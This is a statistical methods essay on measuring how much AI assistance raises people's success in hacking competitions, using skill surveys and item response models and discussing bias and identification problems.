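The most direct comparison of self-ratings with a test in hacking is a decade old. In *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games* (Švábenský and Vykopal, 2017), 67 students and professionals played one of two hacking games. Beforehand, they rated their expertise with three hacking tools on a four-level scale and took a quiz of four to seven questions. In the first game, which 47 people played, the score on five quiz questions explained 17% of the variance in game scores, or 31% when the researchers also counted how certain players were of each answer. The self-ratings explained less than 7%, which was not statistically significant.

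Two players who rated themselves as having no experience completed five of the six levels and scored 79 and 72 points, compared with an average of about 50. Švábenský and Vykopal suggest that experience with particular tools mattered less than they had expected, because players who could use a command line worked out the rest. They also think that three questions with four possible answers were too coarse. A survey with better questions might have been more accurate.

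The quiz was not reliable either. It did not predict scores in the second game, where 16 of the 20 players answered at least three of the four questions correctly, so it could not be used to separate them by skill. One player in the first game answered every quiz question correctly but became frustrated on the second level and stopped with 8 points. The quiz and self-rating together took at most eight minutes, but some players still found them a nuisance.

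*A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) likewise found no significant correlation between people's belief in their own effectiveness and the number of flags they found. Among programmers, though, self-ratings have sometimes predicted performance well. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) measured how quickly 37 programmers could correctly work out what short programs did. Their ratings of themselves against their peers had a correlation of 0.59 with performance, compared with only 0.15 for years of programming.

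A review, *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), reports similar correlations from another experiment, 0.54 for self-rated programming experience on a scale of 1 to 10 and 0.36 for years of experience. But it also describes an experiment in which the correlation with self-rated expertise was practically zero. In two further experiments, with 20 and 21 students, self-ratings separated strong from weak performers better than course grades or a preliminary test did. The review's explanation is that students who study together know how they compare. Players in an international online contest don't have that common reference.

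Years of experience are a poor measure of skill. *Do you really code?* (2021) cites research on Java programmers in which the link between experience and skill was strongest in the first year and disappeared after about four. In a pilot test of 60 people for *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), years of programming in Python correlated at 0.28 with scores on a Python test, and years of programming in general correlated at 0.06. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) argues that job titles and years of experience may also be too coarse to match security professionals to tasks, because their particular skills vary so much.

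The table uses some of these correlations, assuming they are accurate, to show how much of the skill gap would remain after linear adjustment for each measure.

| Measure | Source | Correlation with performance | Skill gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical skills test | *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* | 0.34 | 88% |
| Short quiz | Švábenský and Vykopal | 0.41 | 83% |
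| Short quiz with certainty ratings | Švábenský and Vykopal | 0.56 | 69% |
| Self-rated skill with tools | Švábenský and Vykopal | below 0.27 | over 93% |
| Programmers' self-rating against peers | *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* | 0.59 | 65% |
| Years of programming | *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* | 0.15 | 98% |

These percentages are somewhat too pessimistic, because performance in all of these studies was a noisy indicator of ability. Still, none of the measures comes close to the 0.94 that would make the error small.

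### Novices, experts and AI users

People at different skill levels may misjudge themselves in different ways. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kruger and Dunning in which the weakest quarter of students thought they had done better than 62% of people, when they had done better than about 12%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that the strongest performers slightly underestimated their standing, but that researchers still debate how to interpret and measure the effect.

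One reason for doubt is that the pattern can arise when weak and strong performers know equally little about their own standing. If everybody guessed the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 25. Experienced people can be overconfident too. *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development* (2022) asked 70 students and 73 developers how common certain security flaws were in their own web applications and in other people's. Both groups tended to think they were better than average at avoiding these flaws.

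Overconfidence harms stratification less than inconsistency does. If all weak players overrated themselves by the same amount but still gave lower ratings than strong players, they would still be grouped correctly. Stratification works less well when weak and strong players give the same answer, which lowers r, or when AI users rate themselves differently from equally able non-users.

AI users might well answer the survey differently from equally able non-users. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) covers research suggesting that relying on AI can make people overestimate what they know and credit themselves with what the system supplied. AI users would then rate themselves too high. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) set out to test whether people who overestimate themselves rely on AI less. If they do, non-users would have the inflated ratings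 instead. The table shows the estimated uplift if AI users' survey scores are half a standard deviation higher or lower than those of equally able non-users.

| AI users' scores | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation too low | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| Same as those of equally able non-users | 1.60 | 1.29 |
| Half a standard deviation too high | 1.35 | 0.89 |

If AI users are too modest, adjusting for a survey with r = 0.5 gives a worse estimate than the 1.8 the analyst would get by ignoring skill. If they are too confident, adjusting moves the estimate closer to the truth, or past it. The analyst can't tell from the survey and the results which has happened. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) warns more generally that a hidden influence on both a flawed measurement and the treatment can create new confounding. Enthusiasm for new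 technology could be such an influence if it makes people both rate themselves highly and bring an AI agent.

Some people also lie. *Lie for a Dime* reports four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, in which a substantial number of participants misrepresented themselves to qualify. When researchers sought rare kinds of people, a large proportion of the answers could be false. Experienced hackers are rare, so researchers who pay only them to take part have reason to check their claims. A contest with a beginners' prize would give people a reason to understate their skill.

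### Surveys after the contest

A survey after the contest creates a different problem, because players may judge their skill by how well they have just done. Schachner and Wachter's survey of people who had attempted the Austrian challenge asked about skill and results together. On one task, two of the four self-described beginners succeeded, as did all 14 people who rated themselves higher. The ratings may have been accurate, or solving the task may have led people to rate themselves higher.

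When AI has contributed to the results, ratings like these include part of the uplift, so adjusting for them removes uplift from the estimate. Suppose the players in the invented competition rate themselves by what they achieved, whether or not they used AI. AI users achieved 1.8 logits more, so their scores are 1.8 × r points higher, and the adjusted estimate is 1.8 × (1 − r²). This is 1.35 for r = 0.5 and 0.65 for r = 0.8. If players judged their achievements perfectly (r = 1), the estimate would be zero.

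A randomised trial would be affected too. With no skill gap and a true uplift of 1.0, the same adjustment would give an estimate of 0.75 when r = 0.5 and 0.36 when r = 0.8, whereas comparing the two groups without adjustment would give the right answer on average. Organisers can prevent this by closing the survey before the first task opens and, in a trial, before participants learn whether they will have AI. They should also ask participants what they can do without AI, since someone who has worked with an agent for a year may no longer distinguish what they can do alone from what they can do with it.

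## How does an item response model estimate ability, difficulty and uplift together?

An item response model is a formula for the chance that a given player solves a given task. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and uplift that together best fit the results. The simplest formula describes people working without AI, and the analyst can add terms for AI, survey answers and differences between tasks.

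### The Rasch model

In the Rasch model, the chance of success is

P(solve) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the player's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the same as saying that the log-odds of success equal θ − b, so a player 1 logit above the difficulty has a 73% chance.

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a textbook on applying these methods to AI, emphasises that a comparison between two players does not depend on the task. If one player is 1 logit more able than another, the first has 2.7 times the odds of success on every task, because the task's difficulty, b, cancels out. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, such as the average player or the average task.

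The formula assumes that one number describes a player's skill, so it fits badly if some players are good at cryptography and poor at forensics while others are the reverse. It also assumes that, for a player of known ability, success on one task does not change the chance of success on another. This assumption fails when the solution to one task contains a hint for the next. Truong and Koyejo describe another version of the formula for multiple-choice tests, which includes a minimum chance of success from guessing. Tasks that require a flag rarely need it, because players are unlikely to guess a long hidden string.

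### Four players and four tasks

A small invented grid shows how the model estimates abilities from results. The analyst already knows how difficult the four tasks are from the results of many other players.

| Player | Task 1 (b = −2) | Task 2 (b = −1) | Task 3 (b = 1) | Task 4 (b = 2) | Solved | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | failed | not tried | not tried | 1 of 2 | −1.5 |
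| Ben | not tried | not tried | solved | failed | 1 of 2 | 1.5 |
| Carla | solved | solved | failed | failed | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Dev | solved | failed | solved | failed | 2 of 4 | 0 |

These are maximum likelihood estimates, the abilities that make each player's results most probable. In the Rasch model, a player's estimate is the ability at which the expected number of solved tasks equals the actual number. At an ability of −1.5, Ana has a 62% chance of solving task 1 and a 38% chance of solving task 2, so she is expected to solve one task, as she did. Ben has the same chances on tasks 3 and 4 at an ability of 1.5. Both players solved half of the tasks they tried, but Ben's estimate is 3 logits higher because his tasks were harder.

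Solving a hard task raises a player's estimated ability more than solving an easy one because it is more surprising. A player of ability 0 has an 88% chance of solving task 1 and a 12% chance of solving task 4. Solving task 1 beats expectations by 0.12 of a task, while solving task 4 beats them by 0.88. Failing task 1 falls short by 0.88. Truong and Koyejo show that the fitting procedure adds up these differences for each player and adjusts the estimated ability until they sum to zero.

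Carla and Dev attempted the same tasks and receive the same ability estimate, although Dev solved a harder task and failed an easier one. Under the Rasch model, Carla's pattern of results is 7.4 times as probable as Dev's whatever the player's ability, so seeing one pattern rather than the other is not evidence of ability. Truong and Koyejo prove more generally that when everybody attempts the same tasks, the number solved contains all the information about ability. The model then ranks players exactly as a count of solved tasks would. It improves on the count when players attempt different tasks.

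The model treats a task that a player did not try as no evidence either way. This can be misleading if the player looked at the task, found it too hard and submitted nothing.

The four players' results would not be enough to estimate the difficulties. Everyone who tried task 1 solved it and nobody solved task 4, so the best-fitting difficulty would be infinitely low for task 1 and infinitely high for task 4. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) notes that in the 1970s Fischer and Haberman worked out exactly when finite estimates exist. The paper studies grids of results in which each person attempts only a small share of the tasks, as many competition players do.

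### Tasks that separate players more sharply

The Rasch model assumes that all tasks distinguish equally well between strong and weak players. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each task a discrimination, a, which is a positive number:

P(solve) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When the discrimination a is 1, this is the Rasch model. With a = 2, a player 1 logit above the task's difficulty has an 88% chance of solving it instead of 73%, and a player 1 logit below has a 12% chance instead of 27%. With a = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. A task might have low discrimination because finding the intended approach is mostly luck.

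Solved tasks now count in proportion to their discrimination. If task 3 had a = 2 and the others a = 1, Dev's estimate would rise to 0.92 and Carla's would be 0.04. But the analyst has to estimate twice as many numbers for the tasks.

### A security example with AI agents

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model to the results of AI agents on 250 security tasks. In each task, the agent received real open-source software with vulnerabilities that the researchers had inserted. It had to find and repair them without being told what was wrong. Eleven agents attempted every task four times, with an hour for each attempt, making 11,000 attempts in total.

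Every agent attempted every task, so the estimated abilities follow the agents' overall success rates. The model is still useful because it puts agents and tasks on the same scale. On the task of median difficulty, it predicts a 77% chance of success for the top group of four agents, 61% for the middle two and 42% for the other five. The top group is therefore about 1.5 logits above the bottom one. The model also places the difficulty of 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, so it predicts that this agent has less than a 50% chance of solving each one. When the researchers refitted the model to resampled data, the number of such tasks usually fell between 48 and 78.

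A single ability score per agent does not fully describe the results. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 64%, so the item response model predicts similar patterns for both. But Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on only 44, because GPT-6 Astra more often solved a task every time or never. The agents' ranking also varied with the type of weakness.

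CWE-bench measures agents working alone, not people with AI, so it doesn't estimate uplift. Its task difficulties also may not apply to people, since agents and human teams found different tasks hard in the university CTF that IBM and William & Mary studied.

### Adding AI and survey answers

For people who may have AI, the analyst adds an uplift term to the log-odds of the Rasch model:

log-odds of solving = θ + δA − b

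Here A is 1 if the player had AI for the task and 0 otherwise, and δ (delta) is the uplift in logits. Ability, θ, still means skill without AI. How players got access to AI determines whether the results can separate δ from θ.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) splits the ability of coding agents in a similar way. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and another for its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. Some models appeared with several scaffolds, and some scaffolds with several models, which helped to separate the two contributions. The researchers could then predict how a new combination would perform more accurately than a simple baseline did. The equivalent for uplift would be to observe the same people both with and without AI.

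Survey answers enter through a second formula, which predicts ability:

θ = m + γS + ε

S is the player's survey score, m is the average ability of players who score 0, and γ (gamma) is the extra ability that goes with each additional point. ε (epsilon) is the part of ability that the survey score doesn't predict. It differs from player to player, averages zero and usually follows a bell curve. Suppose S has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and correlates 0.5 with ability, which also has a standard deviation of 1. Then γ is 0.5 and the standard deviation of ε is about 0.87. The model uses the survey score to make a first estimate of the player's ability, then updates it with the player's results.

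Stratification, by contrast, does not use players' results to correct the grouping. The analyst can keep a weak survey in the combined model without relying on it heavily, because the estimate of γ will be small if the answers do not predict results.

### Why abilities should not all be free

A contest with 200 players has 200 unknown abilities. Joint maximum likelihood estimates each one as a separate parameter, along with the task difficulties. When there are few tasks, this distorts the difficulty estimates, and adding more players does not help.

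The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the underlying problem in 1948. Suppose we weigh many objects twice each to find out how much error the scale makes. The best estimate of an object's weight is halfway between its two readings. That estimate fits the readings more closely than the true weight does, so the errors look too small. As we weigh more objects, the estimated variance of the error settles at half its true value. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) explains that each additional object adds an unknown weight and only two readings with which to estimate it.

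The same thing happens with two tasks in the Rasch model. Suppose one is 1 logit harder than the other. Players who solve both or neither give no information about the gap. Among those who solve exactly one, 73% solve the easier one, whatever their ability. Joint maximum likelihood puts each of these players halfway between the two estimated difficulties. If the estimated gap were 1 logit, they would be only half a logit above the easier task, and the model would predict that 62% of them solve it. To match the observed 73%, the estimated gap has to be 2 logits, twice the true value.

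Joint maximum likelihood would distort the uplift estimate in the same way. If every player attempted one task with AI and an equally difficult one without it, the estimate would be twice the true uplift. The distortion shrinks as tasks are added. In simulations, the estimated differences between tasks are too large by a factor of about K/(K − 1), where K is the number of tasks. That makes them roughly 25% too large with five tasks and 5% too large with 20. Truong and Koyejo consider the distortion small for AI benchmarks with more than 100 questions, but most of the competitions and trials described earlier had far fewer tasks.

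One solution is conditional maximum likelihood, which compares only players who solved the same number of tasks, so that ability drops out of the calculation. In the example, it uses the 73% directly and gives the correct gap of 1 logit. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) uses this method throughout. It works only if the number of tasks solved contains all the information about ability, so it does not work for the two-parameter model.

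### Treating players as a sample from a population

Marginal maximum likelihood works for both models. The analyst assumes that abilities come from a population with a particular shape, usually a bell curve, and estimates its mean and spread instead of each player's ability. For each player, the computer does the following:

1. It takes a range of possible abilities and calculates how probable the player's results would be at each one.
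2. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to abilities that are common in the population.

Multiplying the averages for all players gives the marginal likelihood. In symbols,

L = ∏ ∫ P(results | θ, b, δ) f(θ) dθ

where ∏ means multiplying over all players, ∫ … dθ means averaging over all possible abilities, and f(θ) describes how common each ability is. The computer looks for the difficulties, uplift and population spread that make L as large as possible.

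Truong and Koyejo describe a common procedure for this, the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The computer starts with rough difficulties and calculates how probable each ability level is for each player. It then adjusts each task's difficulty until the expected number of players who solve it matches the actual number, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Unlike joint maximum likelihood, this method converges on the true difficulties as more players take part, if the assumptions about the model and the population are right.

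In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst also states in advance which difficulties and uplifts are plausible, as probability distributions called priors. Truong and Koyejo suggest bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 for abilities and between 1 and 2 for difficulties. Combining these priors with the results gives a range of probable values for each unknown. The range for uplift includes the uncertainty about abilities and difficulties. An analyst who first estimates abilities and then treats them as exact will be overconfident about uplift.

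Both approaches pull individual estimates towards the population average, and the pull is stronger when a player has attempted few tasks. In the four-player grid, a population with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 moves Ana's most probable ability from −1.5 to −0.46 and Ben's from 1.5 to 0.46, because two results are not much evidence that someone is far from average. A player who solved all four tasks would have no finite estimate under maximum likelihood, since a higher ability would always fit better, but would get 1.25 with this population. Assuming a population distribution would also give finite estimates for the fifty teams that solved every task in picoCTF 2026, though all fifty would get the same estimate.

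A survey changes the starting point for estimating ability. If survey scores had a correlation of 0.5 with ability, Ana's most probable ability would be 0.03 if she had scored one standard deviation above average and −0.75 if she had scored one below. The survey matters a lot here because she tried only two tasks, and it would matter less after twenty.

The choice of population also affects the uplift estimate. Treating AI users and non-users as one population assumes they are equally skilled on average, which is reasonable after random assignment but not when players choose whether to use AI.

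### A joint model of people and AI

The closest published example, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), covers question answering rather than hacking. It analyses 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered first alone and then with one of two AI models. The paper's Bayesian model estimates the difficulty of each question and two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

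People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. The estimated gain was 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People's ability alone and their ability with AI were related but not the same, with a correlation of at most about 0.64. A model with both abilities predicted unseen answers clearly better than a model with only one. If this is true of hacking too, a single uplift δ for everyone is too simple, because some people will get more out of AI than others with the same hacking skill.

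Riedl and Weidmann found that discrimination varied little between questions, and that the two-parameter model, which allows for this variation, did not reliably improve the predictions. But this is one dataset, and hacking tasks may be less uniform than exam questions.

The 667 people in the study gave only 2,072 answers while working alone, about three each. That is far too few to measure any one person's skill accurately, but it can be enough to estimate how much skill varies across the group, so Riedl and Weidmann make claims about the population, not individuals. Everyone worked alone first, so practice or tiredness might also have affected the gains, but a check using 3,056 further answers suggested that the order did not explain the main results.

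### A different AI effect for each task

AI may help a great deal with one task and not at all with another. The analyst can allow for this with one more term:

log-odds of solving = θ + (δ + ζ)A − b

Now δ is the average uplift over tasks, and ζ (zeta) is a particular task's uplift minus that average. If δ is 1, AI makes no difference on a task with ζ = −1. The values of ζ average zero, and their standard deviation, τ (tau), measures how much uplift varies between tasks.

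Researchers in education developed this model to find out which test questions a teaching programme had affected pupils' results on. *Modeling Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects With the Explanatory Item Response Model* (Gilbert, Kim and Miratrix, 2023) applied it to a reading programme for about 8,000 third-grade pupils. The average effect was not distinguishable from zero, but the programme affected results on some individual questions, which total scores alone would not have shown.

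The largest test so far, *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data* (Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues, 2024), used 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health, with 5.8 million answers to individual questions. Each dataset included a pre-trial measurement of the participants, which the researchers used to predict ability, much as one might use a skills survey.

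Treatment effects varied across items much more in some trials than in others. In a study of masks in Bangladesh, the effect was nearly the same for every COVID-19 symptom, which makes sense if masks work by preventing infection. In a vocabulary study, the effect was more than three standard deviations for one word and much smaller for others, perhaps because the lessons had covered that word. Uplift in hacking seems more likely to resemble the vocabulary study, since an AI model may have learned a lot about one kind of vulnerability and little about another. The AI teams' lead in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition also varied widely between fields, although teams chose whether to use AI.

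### Why ignoring this variation gives false precision

A standard error describes how far an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study. An analyst who assumes the same uplift on every task considers only one source of variation, the choice of people. But with different tasks the answer would also have been different. Gilbert and colleagues give the formula

standard error = √(V + τ²/K)

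where V is the squared standard error from a model with the same effect on every task, τ is the spread of uplift between tasks, and K is the number of tasks.

The table applies this to the invented competition, where AI is assigned at random and tasks vary in difficulty. The figures are approximate standard errors of the average uplift, in logits.

| Entrants | Tasks | Same uplift on every task (τ = 0) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
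|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

If τ = 1, an analyst who ignores the variation in uplift will report the error in the τ = 0 column instead of the correct one in the last column. With 200 entrants and 20 tasks, the reported error is about 40% too small. With 20,000 entrants, it is less than a tenth of the correct value. After a certain point, adding entrants hardly reduces the true error, while quadrupling the number of tasks reduces it substantially.

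In the most extreme of the 75 datasets, allowing for variation made the standard error more than four times as large, equivalent to losing fifteen-sixteenths of the participants. Gilbert and colleagues also show how to check a published result without access to the individual answers. For example, an effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 in a trial with 20 tasks would stop being statistically significant if τ were above 0.52. With only 10 tasks, the threshold would be 0.37. Variation this large occurred in their data.

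Other studies also find that standard errors are too small, but they differ on by how much. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that they could be up to 50% too small. In 24 real antidepressant trials, the spread of effects across 17 symptoms was nearly as large as the average effect. In a simulation for *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025), standard errors from the constant-effect model were 85% to 96% of the true variation, compared with 96% to 106% for the model with varying effects.

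Researchers who care only about the tasks they used do not need the larger standard error. But governments want to know about attacks in general, and the tasks in a trial are a sample of these. Even the larger error covers only new tasks similar to those in the trial, and CTF tasks are not a random sample of real attacks.

The model can also predict uplift on a single new task. If the average uplift in the competition with 200 entrants and 20 tasks is 1.0 logit and τ is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. The range for a new task of the same kind is about 0 to 2, so AI might hardly help with it.

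### When the extra terms mislead

Some apparent differences in uplift come from the tasks' difficulty and discrimination. If nobody solves a task with or without AI, AI will seem to give no uplift on it, although it may have brought people much closer to a solution. This was nearly the case for the harder attack chains in the RAND trial. If AI adds δ to a player's effective ability, the log-odds of success rise by a × δ, so AI will seem to help more on tasks with high discrimination. Gilbert and colleagues checked for this by also fitting the two-parameter model to their 75 datasets, and the estimates of τ were similar.

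The model with task effects also needs a lot of data. Gilbert and colleagues cite simulations suggesting a minimum of about 500 people and 20 tasks, while the RAND trial had 157. Researchers with a smaller study can still use a simpler model, but they should state that its standard error is calculated by assuming equal uplift on every task.

A more serious objection is that the estimate of uplift may be wrong if AI helps some people more than others. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tests a related model by Stoetzer and colleagues, which assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. When individual effects in a simulation varied around an average of 2, the model's estimates were substantially biased. But Gilbert and colleagues cite simulations in which their type of model was fairly robust to unusual or unequal distributions of ability. The two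 sets of simulations used different models and kinds of data, so it isn't clear how large the problem would be in a hacking trial.

If uplift varies between participants, AI users' results can be more spread out than non-users'. Analysts can allow for this by estimating a separate spread for each group. In a randomised trial where everyone attempts the same tasks, they can also compare the average number of tasks solved with and without AI. That comparison does not depend on an item response model, so if it shows an effect in a different direction from the estimate of δ, the model's assumptions are the first thing to check.

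## Can the model separate uplift from ability when people choose whether to use AI?

The model cannot separate uplift from ability if each player appears in the data only with AI or only without it. An item response model can measure how much better AI users perform than non-users, but the results fit any division of that lead between skill and AI. In statistical terms, uplift is not identified, which means that adding players or tasks under the same design would not determine its value.

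### A short proof

In the model with an AI term, the log-odds of solving a task are θ + δA − b. A non-user has A = 0 on every task, so their results depend on θ − b. An AI user has A = 1 on every task, so their results depend on θ + δ − b, where ability and uplift appear only as a sum.

Now take any number c, add it to the uplift δ and subtract it from the ability of every AI user. An AI user's log-odds become

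(θ − c) + (δ + c) − b = θ + δ − b,

which is what they were before. Non-users' log-odds do not change either, because they do not contain δ. Every player has the same chance of solving every task as before, so any set of results is exactly as probable under the new numbers as under the old ones. The two-parameter model has the same problem, since it only multiplies the sum by the task's discrimination.

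In the invented competition, AI users perform 1.8 logits better than non-users. All of these explanations fit the results equally well:

| AI users' lead in ability | Uplift | AI users' lead in performance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 (true) | 1.0 (true) | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |

Software will still give a single estimate if the analyst adds an assumption, sometimes without noticing. Usually the assumption is that all players come from one population with one average ability. The model then estimates an uplift of 1.8 logits with a standard error of about 0.16. This looks precise, but it assumes that AI users and non-users are equally able on average, which is the same as assuming that AI caused the whole gap between them.

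A Bayesian analysis only makes the assumption easier to see. Suppose the analyst's priors for the uplift and for the skill gap are both bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Even with unlimited data, the estimated uplift would be 0.9, give or take 0.7. If the analyst thought a large skill gap was less likely and reduced that prior's standard deviation to 0.5, the estimate from the same data would be 1.4, give or take 0.4. Adding a skills survey to the model removes no more of the skill gap than adjusting for the survey directly.

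### The zero point, the unit and unconnected tasks

The results also leave some other things undetermined, but most are harmless. For example, the choice of zero point does not affect uplift, because uplift is a difference between two points on the scale.

The unit matters more. The Rasch model fixes it by giving every task a discrimination of 1. In the two-parameter model, an analyst could double all the abilities, difficulties and uplifts, halve all the discriminations, and predict the same results. The analyst can fix the unit by setting one task's discrimination to 1. Setting the standard deviation of ability to 1 also works, but it makes the size of the uplift depend on who took part. An uplift of 1 logit is one standard deviation among players whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit, but half of one in an open contest where the standard deviation is 2 logits. *Causal Inference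 for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* recommends tying the scale to one of the measurements instead, because standardised effects can differ between two studies even when the treatment did the same thing in both.

Unconnected groups of tasks are a serious problem. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* treats players and tasks as points in a network, with a line from each player to each task they attempted. If AI users and non-users have separate tracks with no tasks in common, the network splits into two pieces. The analyst could then make all the tasks in one track harder and all its players more able by the same amount without changing any prediction, so even the 1.8-logit gap would not be identified. To avoid this, some players have to attempt tasks from both tracks, or the tracks have to share some tasks.

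### Could some tasks reveal the skill gap?

The formula can also be written as θ − (b − δA), which describes every task as δ logits easier for AI users. An AI that makes people more capable is therefore mathematically the same as one that makes every task easier. Exam researchers face this problem when they look for differential item functioning (DIF), where a question is harder for one group than for equally able people in another group. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that a group's lead in ability can always be rewritten as a shift in the difficulty of all its questions.

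However, the proof leaves only one number, the shift, undetermined. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem for a similar model with normally distributed abilities. With at least three questions and large enough groups, the data determine everything in that model except the shift. If the analyst knew the uplift on one task, they could work out the skill gap and the uplift on every other task.

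When people choose whether to use AI, a competition's results can show how much more AI helps on one task than on another, even if they can't show how much it helps on average. If AI users lead by 2.3 logits on one task and 1.3 on another, AI helps 1 logit more on the first, whatever the skill gap between AI users and others is. This assumes the skill gap is the same on both tasks, which would be false if, say, the people who brought AI were especially good at cryptography.

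One way to find the missing number is to look for a task on which AI makes no difference, because AI users' lead on that task would come only from skill. But choosing the wrong task distorts the estimates of both skill and AI's effect. In a hacking version of a five-question example from Wallin and Huang, AI does not help on the first three tasks, adds 0.6 logits on the fourth and adds 0.8 on the fifth. An analyst who believes the fifth task is the unaffected one will overestimate the AI users' ability by 0.8 logits. AI will then appear to make people worse at each of the first three tasks by 0.8 logits, and the results will fit this account perfectly.

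If nobody knows which tasks are unaffected, the analyst can choose the explanation in which the sizes of the effects on all the tasks have the smallest sum. That gives the right answer in the five-task example, and Chen and colleagues prove that it works whenever more than half of the questions are unaffected and all of them discriminate equally. The assumption that most questions are unaffected is sensible for an exam designed to be fair, but poor for AI, which may help with most tasks. In the invented competition, AI adds 1.0 logit on all 20 tasks, but an analyst using this method would conclude that it adds nothing and that AI users are 1.8 logits more able. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which compares countries' exam results, likewise warns that its method stops giving consistent answers when its assumption about the questions fails.

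People can benefit from AI even on tasks that it cannot solve alone, so it isn't safe to assume that AI has no effect on those tasks. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who could converse with an AI model improved by about 0.8 logits on questions that the model usually got wrong by itself, compared with 1.4 on the others. In a second dataset, where people only received fixed advice with an explanation, they did worse than unaided people on every question that the AI got wrong. The effect can therefore be positive or negative, depending on how people use the AI. AI may also save a player time on one task, which the player then spends on another.

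A related idea starts from what the AI can do alone. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, design job tests in which candidates may use AI. They assume that a candidate either has the skill that a task requires or submits the AI's own output, which passes with probability c. They call c the AI floor and estimate it by running the AI alone many times before the test. If F is the chance that the person has the skill, the chance of passing is

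P = c + (1 − c)F.

If 70% of AI users solved a task with a floor of 40%, then F would be (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 50%. Peh and colleagues are measuring how well people work with AI, which is a different skill from solving the task without it. We therefore can't treat this 50% as the share who could have solved the task without AI, or use it to separate ability from uplift. The formula also doesn't account for people and AI together solving a task that neither could solve alone, as Riedl and Weidmann's participants seem to have done.

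A high floor also makes assisted results less informative about a person's skill. When someone has an even chance of having the skill a task requires, a task with a floor of 0.5 provides only a third as much information as one without a floor, so a test needs three times as many tasks for the same precision. The information falls to zero as the floor approaches 1, and the floor may already be close to 1 for the RAND trial's tasks.

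### Adjusting for ability estimated from assisted results

Comparing AI users with non-users who have the same estimated ability does not solve the problem, even if the estimates come from the competition results instead of a survey. An ordinary Rasch model fitted to those results estimates θ + δ for AI users, which already includes the uplift. An AI user with an estimate of 1.8 has a true ability of about 0.8, but the analyst would compare that person with a non-user whose ability really is 1.8.

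If everyone attempted the same tasks and the analyst uses those results to estimate both ability and AI uplift, the estimated uplift is exactly zero. Players with the same estimated ability solved the same number of tasks, so there is no difference between those who used AI and those who didn't.

Estimating ability from some of the tasks and comparing results on the others does not solve the problem, because AI helped with both. The estimate is then roughly

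lead in performance × (1 − R),

where R is the reliability of the ability estimates, meaning the share of their variation within each group that comes from real differences and not from luck. The table gives approximate results for the invented competition, where AI users lead by 1.8 logits, and for a randomised version of it, where they lead by 1.0. The true uplift is 1.0 in both.

| Tasks used to estimate ability | Reliability | Estimated uplift when players choose | Estimated uplift in a randomised trial |
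|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Measuring ability more accurately makes the answer worse.

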